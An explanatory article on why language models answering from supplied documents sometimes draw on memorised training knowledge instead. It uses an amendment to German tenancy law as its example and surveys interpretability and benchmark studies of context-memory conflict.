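# Hallucinated answers to questions about supplied documents, and training data too large to audit

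## Answering questions from a supplied document

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of writing. People increasingly use these models to answer questions about specific documents. A tenant might paste a paragraph of tenancy law into a chatbot and ask what it requires, or a company might connect a model to its policies so that staff can ask about them. The answer should come from the supplied text. Sometimes part of it comes instead from facts the model absorbed during training, and the answer may then contradict the document or attribute to it something it does not contain.

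Researchers treat unsupported answers about a supplied document as one form of hallucination, a loose term for fluent output without a proper basis. Law is a good example because exact wording matters and legislatures keep changing it. The problem also matters to lawyers in practice. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 558 Bavarian attorneys in which 73.1% of those who used AI tools, or planned to, named legal research as an application.

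### From the document to the answer

Either the user supplies a document by pasting it in, or a search step finds it. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the prompt (the text the model receives as input), and the model answers from them. When a statute changes, the operator can update the collection without retraining the model. Prior and colleagues describe one such tool, the Statutory Research Assistant, which splits a legal code into individual provisions and tags each with its place in the code, its defined terms and its cross-references. A keyword filter then produces a shortlist, from which the model selects the relevant provisions. Splitting the code this way makes it searchable, but the prompt can then include one paragraph of a section without the next.

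To build the prompt, the software then typically joins an instruction, the document and the question into a single string and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for answering from a passage, in which one line joins passage *C* and question *Q* and tokenises them together. Headings or markers may show where the document begins and ends, but these too reach the model as tokens.

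Generation is a loop. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the string. Then it does the same again with the longer string. In notation, the model picks the *t*-th token of the answer from the distribution

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, Q)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer so far. The answer's own opening therefore shapes the rest of it. Once the model has written "the tenant must send a signed", the word "letter" becomes a likely continuation almost regardless of the passage.

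The formula leaves implicit the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that turn the string into scores. The developer sets most of their values in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a corpus that usually runs to trillions of tokens. Good prediction requires grammar and vocabulary, but also facts, since the right continuation of "the capital of France is" depends on one. The model stores all of these in the same weights. The research term for the stored facts is parametric knowledge; a plainer term is memorised knowledge. An operator cannot turn it off while the model reads a contract, and the model would not read very well without it, because it also learned what "lease" and "termination" mean in pretraining.

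A supplied document shifts the odds of each next word but does not replace what the model's weights contain. Zhang and colleagues measure the shift by computing the next-token distribution twice, once with the passage and once with the question alone. They then take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 when the distributions match and can rise to 1. Researchers call the answer produced without the passage a closed-book answer. In the paper's illustration, the passage concerns "Paris 2024", but ordinary decoding still favours "Tokyo". Whether an answer follows the passage or the weights depends on processes inside the model that researchers have only partly traced.

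### Why the answer does not show where it came from

On each pass through the loop, the model computes one set of probabilities and chooses one token. The token comes with no record of whether the passage or the model's memorised knowledge raised its score more, and the finished sentence reads the same in either case.

When the supplied document and the model's training data agree, the text of an answer cannot show which one it came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) names this situation and points out that it is common, because the collections that RAG systems search often overlap with pretraining data. A model may correctly answer a question about a well-known statute without using the copy in the prompt.

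When the passage and the model's memory disagree, an answer that matches only one of them probably came from that source. But *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring the source this way, because the method confuses where a fact came from with how the model resolved the conflict. The paper instead uses a dataset, AttriWiki, built so that only one source is available for each answer. Either the passage contains the fact and tests show that the model cannot recall it, or the model can recall it and the passage does not help.

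A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls the reply a source report and describes several ways a model might produce one. It might reread the document, check the answer against its memorised knowledge, or use traces of the original process that remain in its cache, the stored intermediate results of its computation. Only the traces are evidence of where the answer came from. The other two methods test whether the answer fits a source, and an answer can fit a source it did not come from. Automatic attribution methods score how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer, but every method that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examined performed near chance at separating the document's contribution from that of the model's own knowledge.

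A reader who has the document can check whether it supports a claim, regardless of where the claim came from. Some schemes that appear to label a claim's origin actually label whether the text supports it. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, has annotators sort the sentences of an answer into types, including "Retrieval" for sentences that the retrieved text at least partly supports and "Model" for sentences based on the model's own knowledge. A sentence qualifies as "Model" only if its content cannot be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the question, the retrieved text or the rest of the answer. A fact recalled from pretraining therefore counts as "Retrieval" if it also appears in the retrieved text.

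### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied document, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction from earlier work by Maynez and colleagues, but noted that other researchers had judged factual accuracy against the source text, which removes the distinction. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, counts training data as a source alongside the user's input, so an outdated answer that is consistent with that data can be factually wrong without being a hallucination. Because researchers still define these terms differently, two hallucination rates may measure different things.

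Section 574b of the German Civil Code illustrates the distinction. It governs the form and timing of a tenant's objection, on grounds of hardship, to a landlord's notice of termination. Previously, the objection had to be in writing, which in German law means a handwritten signature. The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to reduce bureaucracy, replaced *schriftlich* ("in writing") in the section's first sentence with *in Textform* ("in text form"), a change that the legal publisher Haufe dates to 1 January 2025. Prior and colleagues, in a benchmark question built on this amendment, explain that text form requires only a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. The tenancy bill that the German government sent to parliament in July 2026, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete*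 (2026), would not change section 574b.

Suppose a tenant gives a model only the new first sentence, under which the tenant must declare the objection in text form, and asks what that sentence requires. The model's answer may contain several claims, meaning minimal factual statements that a reader can check separately.

| | True under current German law | False under current German law |
|---|---|---|
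| **The document supports it** | "The tenant must declare the objection in text form." | None, as long as the document is the current sentence. With the pre-2025 sentence in its place: "The tenant must object in writing." |
| **The document does not support it** | "If the landlord gave timely notice of the right to object, its form and its deadline, the landlord may refuse to continue the lease when the objection comes later than two months before the lease ends." | "The tenant must send a signed letter." "An objection without reasons is invalid." |

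The claim about the signed letter is contradicted, meaning that the document shows it to be false. A model relying on memorised knowledge would be likely to make this claim, since almost anything written about the section before 2025 gives the old rule.

The claim about the deadline is true but unsupported, because the document neither states nor implies it. It comes from the section's second paragraph, which the tenant did not supply. In the lecture *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses (§§ 574ff. BGB)*, Siegmund (2024), a presiding judge at a German regional court, explains that missing the deadline entitles the landlord to refuse to continue the lease but does not by itself extinguish the tenant's claim. In practice the result is usually the same. But if the landlord never informed the tenant of the right to object, the tenant can still object at the first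 hearing of the eviction case. An answer that gives a flat two-month cut-off is therefore closer to being false.

The claim about reasons is unsupported and false. The first sentence doesn't mention reasons, and Siegmund confirms that an objection is valid without them.

A claim that contradicts the supplied document can also be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. An answer that water is odorless is unfaithful to that passage, although it is true. The same happens if the tenant's dispute dates from 2023 and the supplied document correctly gives the old wording of the law. The answer "Text form is enough" would be right under today's law but would contradict the document.

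*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) turns the two standards into rules for marking an answer as hallucinated. Write *R* for the document, *a* for the answer and *c* for a claim in it; $R \models c$ means that the document gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if it contains any claim the document does not support:

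$$\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c$$

The factual rule is narrower and flags an answer only if $R \models \neg c$ holds for some claim $c$, or if some claim is a specific factual statement, such as a date or a name, that human annotators judged untrue. Both rules flag the signed letter, but only the faithfulness rule flags the deadline. If the document is the outdated sentence, an answer that repeats it passes the faithfulness rule and fails the factual one.

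Applying either rule requires some outside knowledge. "An email is enough" relies on the definition of text form in another section of the code, 126b, even though it looks like a plain paraphrase of the new sentence. A strict grader who has only the new sentence could call the claim unsupported, but most readers would probably accept it as part of what the words mean. Even the verdict on the signed letter assumes the grader knows that text form is less demanding than written form.

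### When a true addition does harm

Objecting to the deadline may seem pedantic, because the claim is correct and a tenant who doesn't know about the deadline could lose their home.

Whether an answer should use outside knowledge depends on the question. A tenant who asks "How do I object to this notice?" wants advice, so an answer confined to the first sentence would be poor. Outside knowledge is welcome here, as long as the answer identifies it as such and does not attribute it to the sentence. The same applies when someone asks what a technical term in a contract means, or whether a clause is usual.

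A tenant who asks "What does this text say?" has a different need. Suppose the supplied document is now the landlord's termination letter, and the tenant wants to know whether it gives a deadline for objecting. Under section 574b, a landlord who failed to point out the right to object, its form and its deadline in good time cannot hold the tenant to the two-month deadline. If the model takes the two-month rule from memorised knowledge and attributes it to the letter, it may describe the rule correctly, but the tenant may still give up a defence they had because the letter omitted the deadline. Anyone who uses a model to find out what is missing from a document runs the same risk.

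A second reason for caution, which applies even when an omission has no consequences, is that a model can draw both the correct deadline and the obsolete signature rule from memorised knowledge and state them with equal confidence. A user who has only the first sentence can check the signed letter against it but can't check the deadline, so from the user's perspective it is luck that the deadline was correct.

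### Errors that look similar

A retrieval miss occurs earlier, at the search step. If the search returns the pre-2025 wording or a neighbouring section, and the model reports it correctly, the answer is faithful to the retrieved text but wrong. The fault lies with the search or the collection, so making the model stick more closely to its document would not help. Better search does not fix errors the model makes when it has the right passages. Prior and colleagues note earlier work on legal question answering in which finding more of the relevant passages did not guarantee better answers, since the model still had to reason over them.

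In a misreading, the prompt contains the right text but the model misinterprets it, even if it has memorised no conflicting fact. For example, a model might take "two months before the lease ends" to mean two months after the notice arrived. Misreadings are hard to distinguish from intrusions of memorised knowledge because both can produce claims that contradict the document. The signed letter could come from the old rule or from confusing text form with written form. If the closed-book answer, given without any document, also requires a signed letter, the old rule is the more likely explanation.

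Invented court cases are probably the best-known legal hallucination. They often arise when a user asks for legal authorities without supplying any, and the model produces a plausible name and citation for a judgment that no court gave. If the model instead states an outdated rule, a user who looks it up may well find respectable sources that confirm it, because it was once the law.

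## How memorised facts and supplied text compete inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small and open, has 48 layers. After the last layer, the model computes the scores for the next token from only the vector at the end of the text so far. A supplied document or a memorised fact can therefore affect the next token only if information from it reaches that final position.

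Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At the final position, a head computes a weight for every token so far, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the final vector. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at one position and adds the result back, without moving information between positions. The words "text form" in a pasted statute can therefore affect the answer only through attention heads.

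Since every component adds its output to a running total, researchers can split the final scores into contributions. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, a study of unfaithful answers in RAG systems, use a formula equivalent to

$$\text{scores} = \Big(x + \sum_{l,h} \text{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \text{FFN}^{l}\Big)\, W_U$$

where $x$ is the starting vector of the last token, $\text{Attn}^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\text{FFN}^{l}$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward part, and the matrix $W_U$ converts the total into one score per token in the vocabulary. The formula omits a rescaling step before the conversion. It also hides the fact that later components work on whatever earlier ones have added, which matters for several of the findings below.

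### Where memorised facts are stored

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what those parameters contain. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of the matrix $K$ is a "key", and the same row of $V$ is its "value". The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key, and the function $f$ typically sets negative matches to zero or close to it. The stronger a match, the more of the paired value goes into the output.

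Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the matching texts often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers also carried information about the next token. The token that a value favoured most was the one that followed the key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

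This experiment is the usual basis for calling feed-forward layers stores of facts, but it found patterns of text, most of which were not facts in any ordinary sense. A single key doesn't usually determine the layer's output either. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. Researchers still use the key-value description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. On that interpretation, the old rule in section 574b would be spread over many entries, each of which matches text about tenancy and termination and slightly raises the score of "written".

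### How the model copies from the document

The best-known copying mechanism is induction. If the prompt contains "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", an induction head at the final position attends to the word that followed the same phrase earlier and raises the score of "Italy". In the tenancy example, once the answer has reached "The tenant must declare the objection in", such a head can find the matching words in the statute and raise the score of "text".

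Copying doesn't always need a repeated phrase. Sun and colleagues use the broader term "copying heads" for attention heads whose weights tend to raise the score of whichever token they attend to. This definition depends only on the weights, so a copying head can copy from the question or the answer so far, as well as from the supplied document.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for where memorised facts and supplied text compete inside a model. They put a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome," before questions about capital cities that the model could answer unaided. They then disabled parts of two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

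Disabling early feed-forward layers had a large effect, and disabling late ones had almost none. The attention heads in the middle and late layers mattered most for the final position. Jin and colleagues infer three stages. First, early feed-forward layers add related information to the vectors for "France" and "Rome". Attention heads then carry the question to the final position, and later heads retrieve an answer. Some of these later heads, which Jin and colleagues call memory heads, mainly extract "Paris" from the vector for "France", which now contains memorised associations. Others, which they call context heads, mainly copy "Rome" from the false sentence. Memorised knowledge therefore also passes through attention, even if feed-forward layers supplied it.

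To test whether the heads cause the choice, the researchers switched off a small number of one kind or the other. Across eight models, switching off context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the share from the supplied sentence from 50.3% to 88.8%. Similar interventions have since become candidate remedies. Another test is relevant to anyone who supplies several passages at once. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it did so by copying from the true sentence. Memorised knowledge can therefore affect which passage a model copies, while the answer still looks well supported.

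The two groups of heads are not cleanly separated. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, repeated the exercise on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, using fluent paragraphs as well as bare false sentences. Switching off one influential head raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 when the document was a bare sentence but lowered it by 0.17 when it was a paragraph. Two of the top four heads reversed in this way. A head's contribution depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so "memory head" describes what a head mostly does under particular conditions.

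Interventions also interfere with one another. Li and colleagues found that the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 when the prompt contained a fluent false paragraph. Intervening on the single most effective component raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The supplied document is the current first sentence of section 574b, and the answer so far reads "The tenant must declare the objection in". The example considers only two possible next tokens, "written" and "text".

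| Source of the contribution | Score for "written" (form) | Score for "text" (form) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and topic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Memory heads | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Late feed-forward layers | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Context heads | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **4.5** | **5.5** |

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum:

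$$P(\text{text}) = \frac{e^{5.5}}{e^{5.5}+e^{4.5}} \approx 0.73 \qquad P(\text{written}) \approx 0.27$$

A system that always picks the most likely token answers correctly, but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities outputs the old rule about a quarter of the time, even though the correct text is in the prompt.

If the context heads contribute only 2.0 to "text", its total falls to 4.0, and "written" leads with a probability of 0.62. "Written" has the same probability if the context heads work as before but the late feed-forward layers add 3.0 to it instead of 1.5, which brings its total to 6.0 against 5.5 for "text". Distinguishing these two cases would require measurements inside the model.

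### Finding the right passage and losing it

Sun and colleagues made such measurements on realistic answers. They used Llama2-7B-chat, a 2023 Meta model with seven billion parameters, and RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which human annotators had marked unsupported or contradicted passages. The supplied text was accurate.

They computed two scores. To measure use of the document, they took the tokens each attention head attended to most and calculated how similar those tokens' final vectors were to the answer token's final vector. To measure use of memorised knowledge, they decoded the running total into next-token probabilities before and after each feed-forward layer, and took the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher document score on faithful answers than on unfaithful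 ones. The late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more when the answer was unfaithful.

Sun and colleagues checked which part of the document the heads attended to most while the model produced unfaithful words, and it was the right part in 77.5% of cases. The information then got lost on the way to the output. In the tenancy example, the model would attend to "in text form" and still write "signed letter". Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, though they did not test this. The 77.5% figure also depends on another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the passage was the right one.

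To test for causation, they scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change disrupted the model's faithful answers more than the same change to neighbouring components did. This supports a causal role for the heads and layers, but multiplying an output by ten tests an extreme excess, and ordinary unfaithful answers may involve a much smaller one.

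The role of the late feed-forward layers is harder to reconcile with the results of Jin and colleagues, who found that disabling them made little difference. The two studies used different models and interventions, and naming a capital is much simpler than summarising a news story. The memory score also includes any change a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, even changes to grammar or phrasing. A high score need not mean that the model had firmly memorised a conflicting fact. When Llama2-7B could answer correctly without the document, its feed-forward layers changed the prediction less than they did in unfaithful answers. Some of that difference may come from the model filling a gap in its knowledge with something plausible.

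### Small signals that can tip the balance

The wording around a claim in a supplied text can change whether a model follows the text or its memorised facts. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave four models of three to eight billion parameters false statements such as "The grass is definitely purple" and hedged versions such as "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The models followed the confident version far more often. The researchers then found a direction in the models' internal vectors that tracked how authoritative the wording was, and swapped the values along it between matching prompts. By their measure, the swaps closed 68% of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random swaps had almost no effect. This measure adds the effects of swapping in both directions,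 so the average swap closed half as much, or about a third of the gap in Qwen.

The direction did not carry over well to other subjects. One learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for one learned from questions about materials. In another test, on facts about countries and US states, the researchers could read a prompt's stated authority from the model's vectors almost perfectly, yet changing it at any single layer barely affected the answers. Researchers may therefore detect a signal that the model does not use, or does not use in a form they can easily isolate.

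Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that it was easier to make a model copy from the document than recall from memory. They steered three models of one to two billion parameters by adding a vector to each model's internal state. A strength of 3 was enough to induce copying. Restoring recall took a strength of 30, worked only when the vector was added at the tokens of the false answer, and sometimes garbled the output. The prompt already included an instruction to copy the answer from the context where possible, which may explain part of the difference.

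Entropy neurons are a tiny group of units in the last feed-forward layer. They change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, but only moderately affect which tokens rank highest. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) argue that these neurons hold back copying from the supplied text. The researchers fixed the neurons at their average activation in five models, the largest with eight billion parameters, and counted how often the answer switched between the supplied sentence, the memorised fact and something else.

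The switches were rare, occurring on 0.1% of prompts in Pythia-1.4B and 1.0% in Phi-1.5. They were often more frequent than when random groups of the same number of neurons were disabled, and the groups are very small (12 neurons in Phi-1.5), so the effect may well be real. But the evidence that entropy neurons bias the model towards memory over the document is weak. Disabling them moved the model from the memorised answer to the supplied one more often than the random baseline in only two of the five models, Phi-1.5 (0.4% against 0.2%) and Mistral-7B (2.2% against 0.6%). In the other three, the extra copying came from prompts on which the model had originally given neither answer. The result also depends on how the neurons are disabled. Setting them near the top of their normal range instead of at the average changed the source of the answer for 99.5% of prompts in Llama-3-8B, but for only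 1.0% in Phi-1.5.

### When memory contradicts itself

In the worked example, memory gave some support to both forms. That is realistic for an amended law, since a pretraining corpus may contain many pages with the old rule and a few with the new one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied this situation with no document in the prompt. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people, giving half of them two versions that disagreed about a university or an employer, and continued training four models of one to four billion parameters on these biographies. They did the same with DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts, including some that change over time and some that are disputed.

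Training GPT-2 XL on contradictory biographies made little difference to its certainty through most of the network. From layer 40 of 48, it became less certain, while a comparison model trained on one biography per person kept growing more certain up to the end. The other three models showed the same split in their late layers.

Pham and colleagues then tried to flip answers from one memorised version to the other. Their most effective method overall, taken from Li and colleagues, runs the model twice and amplifies selected attention heads on the second run. It flipped 84% to 99% of the answers about fictional people, depending on the model, but only 48% to 78% of those about real facts. This is probably because real facts occur in many places in the original training data, which leaves fewer heads that support only one version. OPT-2.7B, for instance, had an average of 13.9 such heads for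 the fictional facts and 7.1 for the real ones.

The researchers also looked for a single set of attention heads that handles every kind of conflict. Intervening on the heads that mattered in at least half of the fictional cases flipped only 3% to 29% of the real ones. They conclude that each version probably has its own pathway, with the prompt determining which is stronger. They intervened only on attention heads, so a shared mechanism in the feed-forward layers remains possible.

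### Larger models, reasoning and longer answers

Most of these experiments used open models with at most eight billion parameters, because intervening on a model requires access to its weights and takes less compute when the model is small. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every family, the scores of the memorised and the supplied capital separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which fits the findings of Jin and colleagues. Larger models also gave the memorised answer more often, partly because the smallest ones had not memorised some of the facts. But rephrasing the question alone could change the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in the same model, so any measured balance between memory and document depends on the prompt as well as the model.

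The 31 models include three from the Ministral-3 family with additional training for reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before answering. These gave memorised answers 5 points less often on average than their base versions, whereas the ordinary instruction-trained versions gave them 21 points more often. The main test covered only the first ten tokens of each response, so it could not show what happens when a reasoning model works through a passage at length. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) examined how conflicting information appears in the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Two models are limited evidence for the paper's claim that these patterns are inherent to modern language models.

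Current commercial models may also follow supplied text more often than older models did. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a single sentence that contradicted a known fact. They followed the sentence at least 97.6% of the time, whereas Jin and colleagues measured a roughly even split in older models. The experiment examined only the answers, so it can't be used to determine whether the same kinds of heads are involved.

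The test material is also simpler than legal text. Most experiments create a conflict by inserting a false statement, and the answer is a single name or word. When a statute has been amended, the document is right and the memorised version is out of date. The answer runs to several sentences, so the two sources compete again at every token.

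## When the document contradicts what the model learned

Researchers give models documents that contradict answers the models can already produce, then measure how often the models keep the memorised answer. This kind of contradiction is called a context-memory conflict. Published rates range from close to zero to more than 90%. The studies differ in how researchers wrote the document, what task they gave the model, and how well the model had already learned the fact.

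### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name or number of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan rather than Germany in 1917. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They ran most of their tests on T5, an older model that they had trained further on question-answering datasets.

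A T5 model trained on Natural Questions, a general set of questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on NewsQA, which covers news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It often gave neither answer, as when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" and the model answered "the oiled bird".

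To compare conditions, Longpre and colleagues used a memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.20/0.70, or about 29%.

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's own question-answering training, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Much of what the model "remembered" therefore probably came from question-answering training rather than pretraining. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) uses the same comparison to separate the two. Models trained with passages that were less relevant ignored the text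 more, while adding altered passages to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. On familiar questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped passages were too easy to dismiss because swapping one name leaves the surrounding text unchanged. In their example, the passage calls London the capital of the USA but also mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answers "Washington D.C."

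The researchers instead tested models with fluent passages that contradicted their memorised answers. Each of eight models first answered questions from memory and wrote background text to support each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage arguing for a different answer. The researchers dropped passages that did not support the intended answer, and questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own background text. Finally, the models chose between the memorised answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

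On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, two such passages displaced most memorised answers. Excluding "uncertain" responses, ChatGPT kept 3.7% of its memorised answers, GPT-4 8.9% and Google's PaLM2 15.8%. Given passages with swapped names, the same three models tended to keep their own answers. Because the models were identical, the wording of the passages must explain that difference. Wording can't fully explain the difference from the 2021 results, which came from smaller models with specialised training.

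The models kept more of their memorised answers when the prompt included evidence for them. With one passage supporting the memorised answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept 43.0% of its answers and GPT-4 kept 65.4%. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4 kept 80%. When two passages contradicted its answer and only one supported it, GPT-4 still kept about half.

Length also mattered when a passage contradicted the model's memory. When Xie and colleagues cut that passage down to its bare answer, the share of ChatGPT's responses that followed it fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the passage that agreed with memory made almost no difference, apparently because it takes little text to bring out a fact the model already holds.

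### Confidence and plausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the contradiction. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from drug-information pages, news reports, Olympic records and Wikipedia articles, then changed the answer in each source text by increasing amounts. They multiplied doses and other quantities by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. A name such as Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

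The six models Wu and colleagues tested accepted small alterations more readily than large ones. The models also followed the document less when they were more confident in the answers they gave without it. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the tokens in those answers, for the three models whose token probabilities were available. A rise of 10 percentage points in that average lowered the share of answers that followed the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model.

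The models also kept their own answers much more often when those answers were right. When the document was wrong and the model's answer was correct, models kept their answer 21% (Llama-3) to 59% (Claude Opus) of the time. When the document was correct and the model's answer was wrong, they kept it only 4% to 7% of the time.

For an amended statute, the relevant figure is 4% to 7%, but it probably understates the risk because many of the wrong closed-book answers were guesses. GPT-4o, for example, answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a document. A model is likely to assign a much higher closed-book probability to a legal rule that appeared on hundreds of pretraining pages than to a guess at a basketball score.

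*ClashEval* measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness to the document, so a model succeeds when it rejects a wrong dose in the document. The prompt's wording also affected the results. GPT-4 followed the document less when a "loose" prompt invited it to use its judgement than when a "strict" prompt demanded literal adherence.

### Three kinds of conflict

In a May 2026 study, Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier results disagree because researchers tested models in different situations, which the study divides into three "regimes" of conflict. In the first, the model is given a contradicting document and nothing else. In the second, its own answer is also an option. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

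The experiment covered these situations with 450 PopQA questions and 9,970 calls to five models. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. The "document" was one sentence that stated a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another director's name when the question asked who directed a film.

| Model | Correct without a document | Followed the sentence alone | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
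|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The single sentence offered no evidence, so a document can override a memorised answer in the three commercial models without a fluent argument. Llama 4 Maverick rejected the sentence's claim more often, and a few of these rejections were reasonable. For example, one sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

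For the second situation, Jeripity Venkata placed the model's closed-book answer in the conversation as its own earlier reply, then presented the contradicting sentence. Claude and GPT-5.5 now followed that sentence about 85% of the time. Putting "You said" and the answer in a single message instead had a smaller effect on Claude and almost none on GPT-5.5. The comparison is imperfect because the two-turn version also included a statement that a new source disagreed. DeepSeek fell to 53.4%, partly because about a quarter of its responses followed neither source.

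This version resembles an ordinary conversation. A tenant may ask a chatbot how to object to a termination notice, get the old rule about a signed letter, and only then paste in the current section. The prompt then includes the model's earlier reply.

Well-known facts were harder to displace. After committing to an answer, Claude followed the sentence in 95.3% of cases for the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% for the most-viewed. Jeripity Venkata estimated the trend with a logistic regression, which has the form

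$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \ln(v+1)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model follows the document, $v$ is the number of page views, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, so a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ was between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models.

With a coefficient of −0.38, each unit of log popularity multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.38}$, or about 0.68. At −0.50, the factor is about 0.61. If the logarithm is natural, one unit corresponds to about 2.7 times as many page views.

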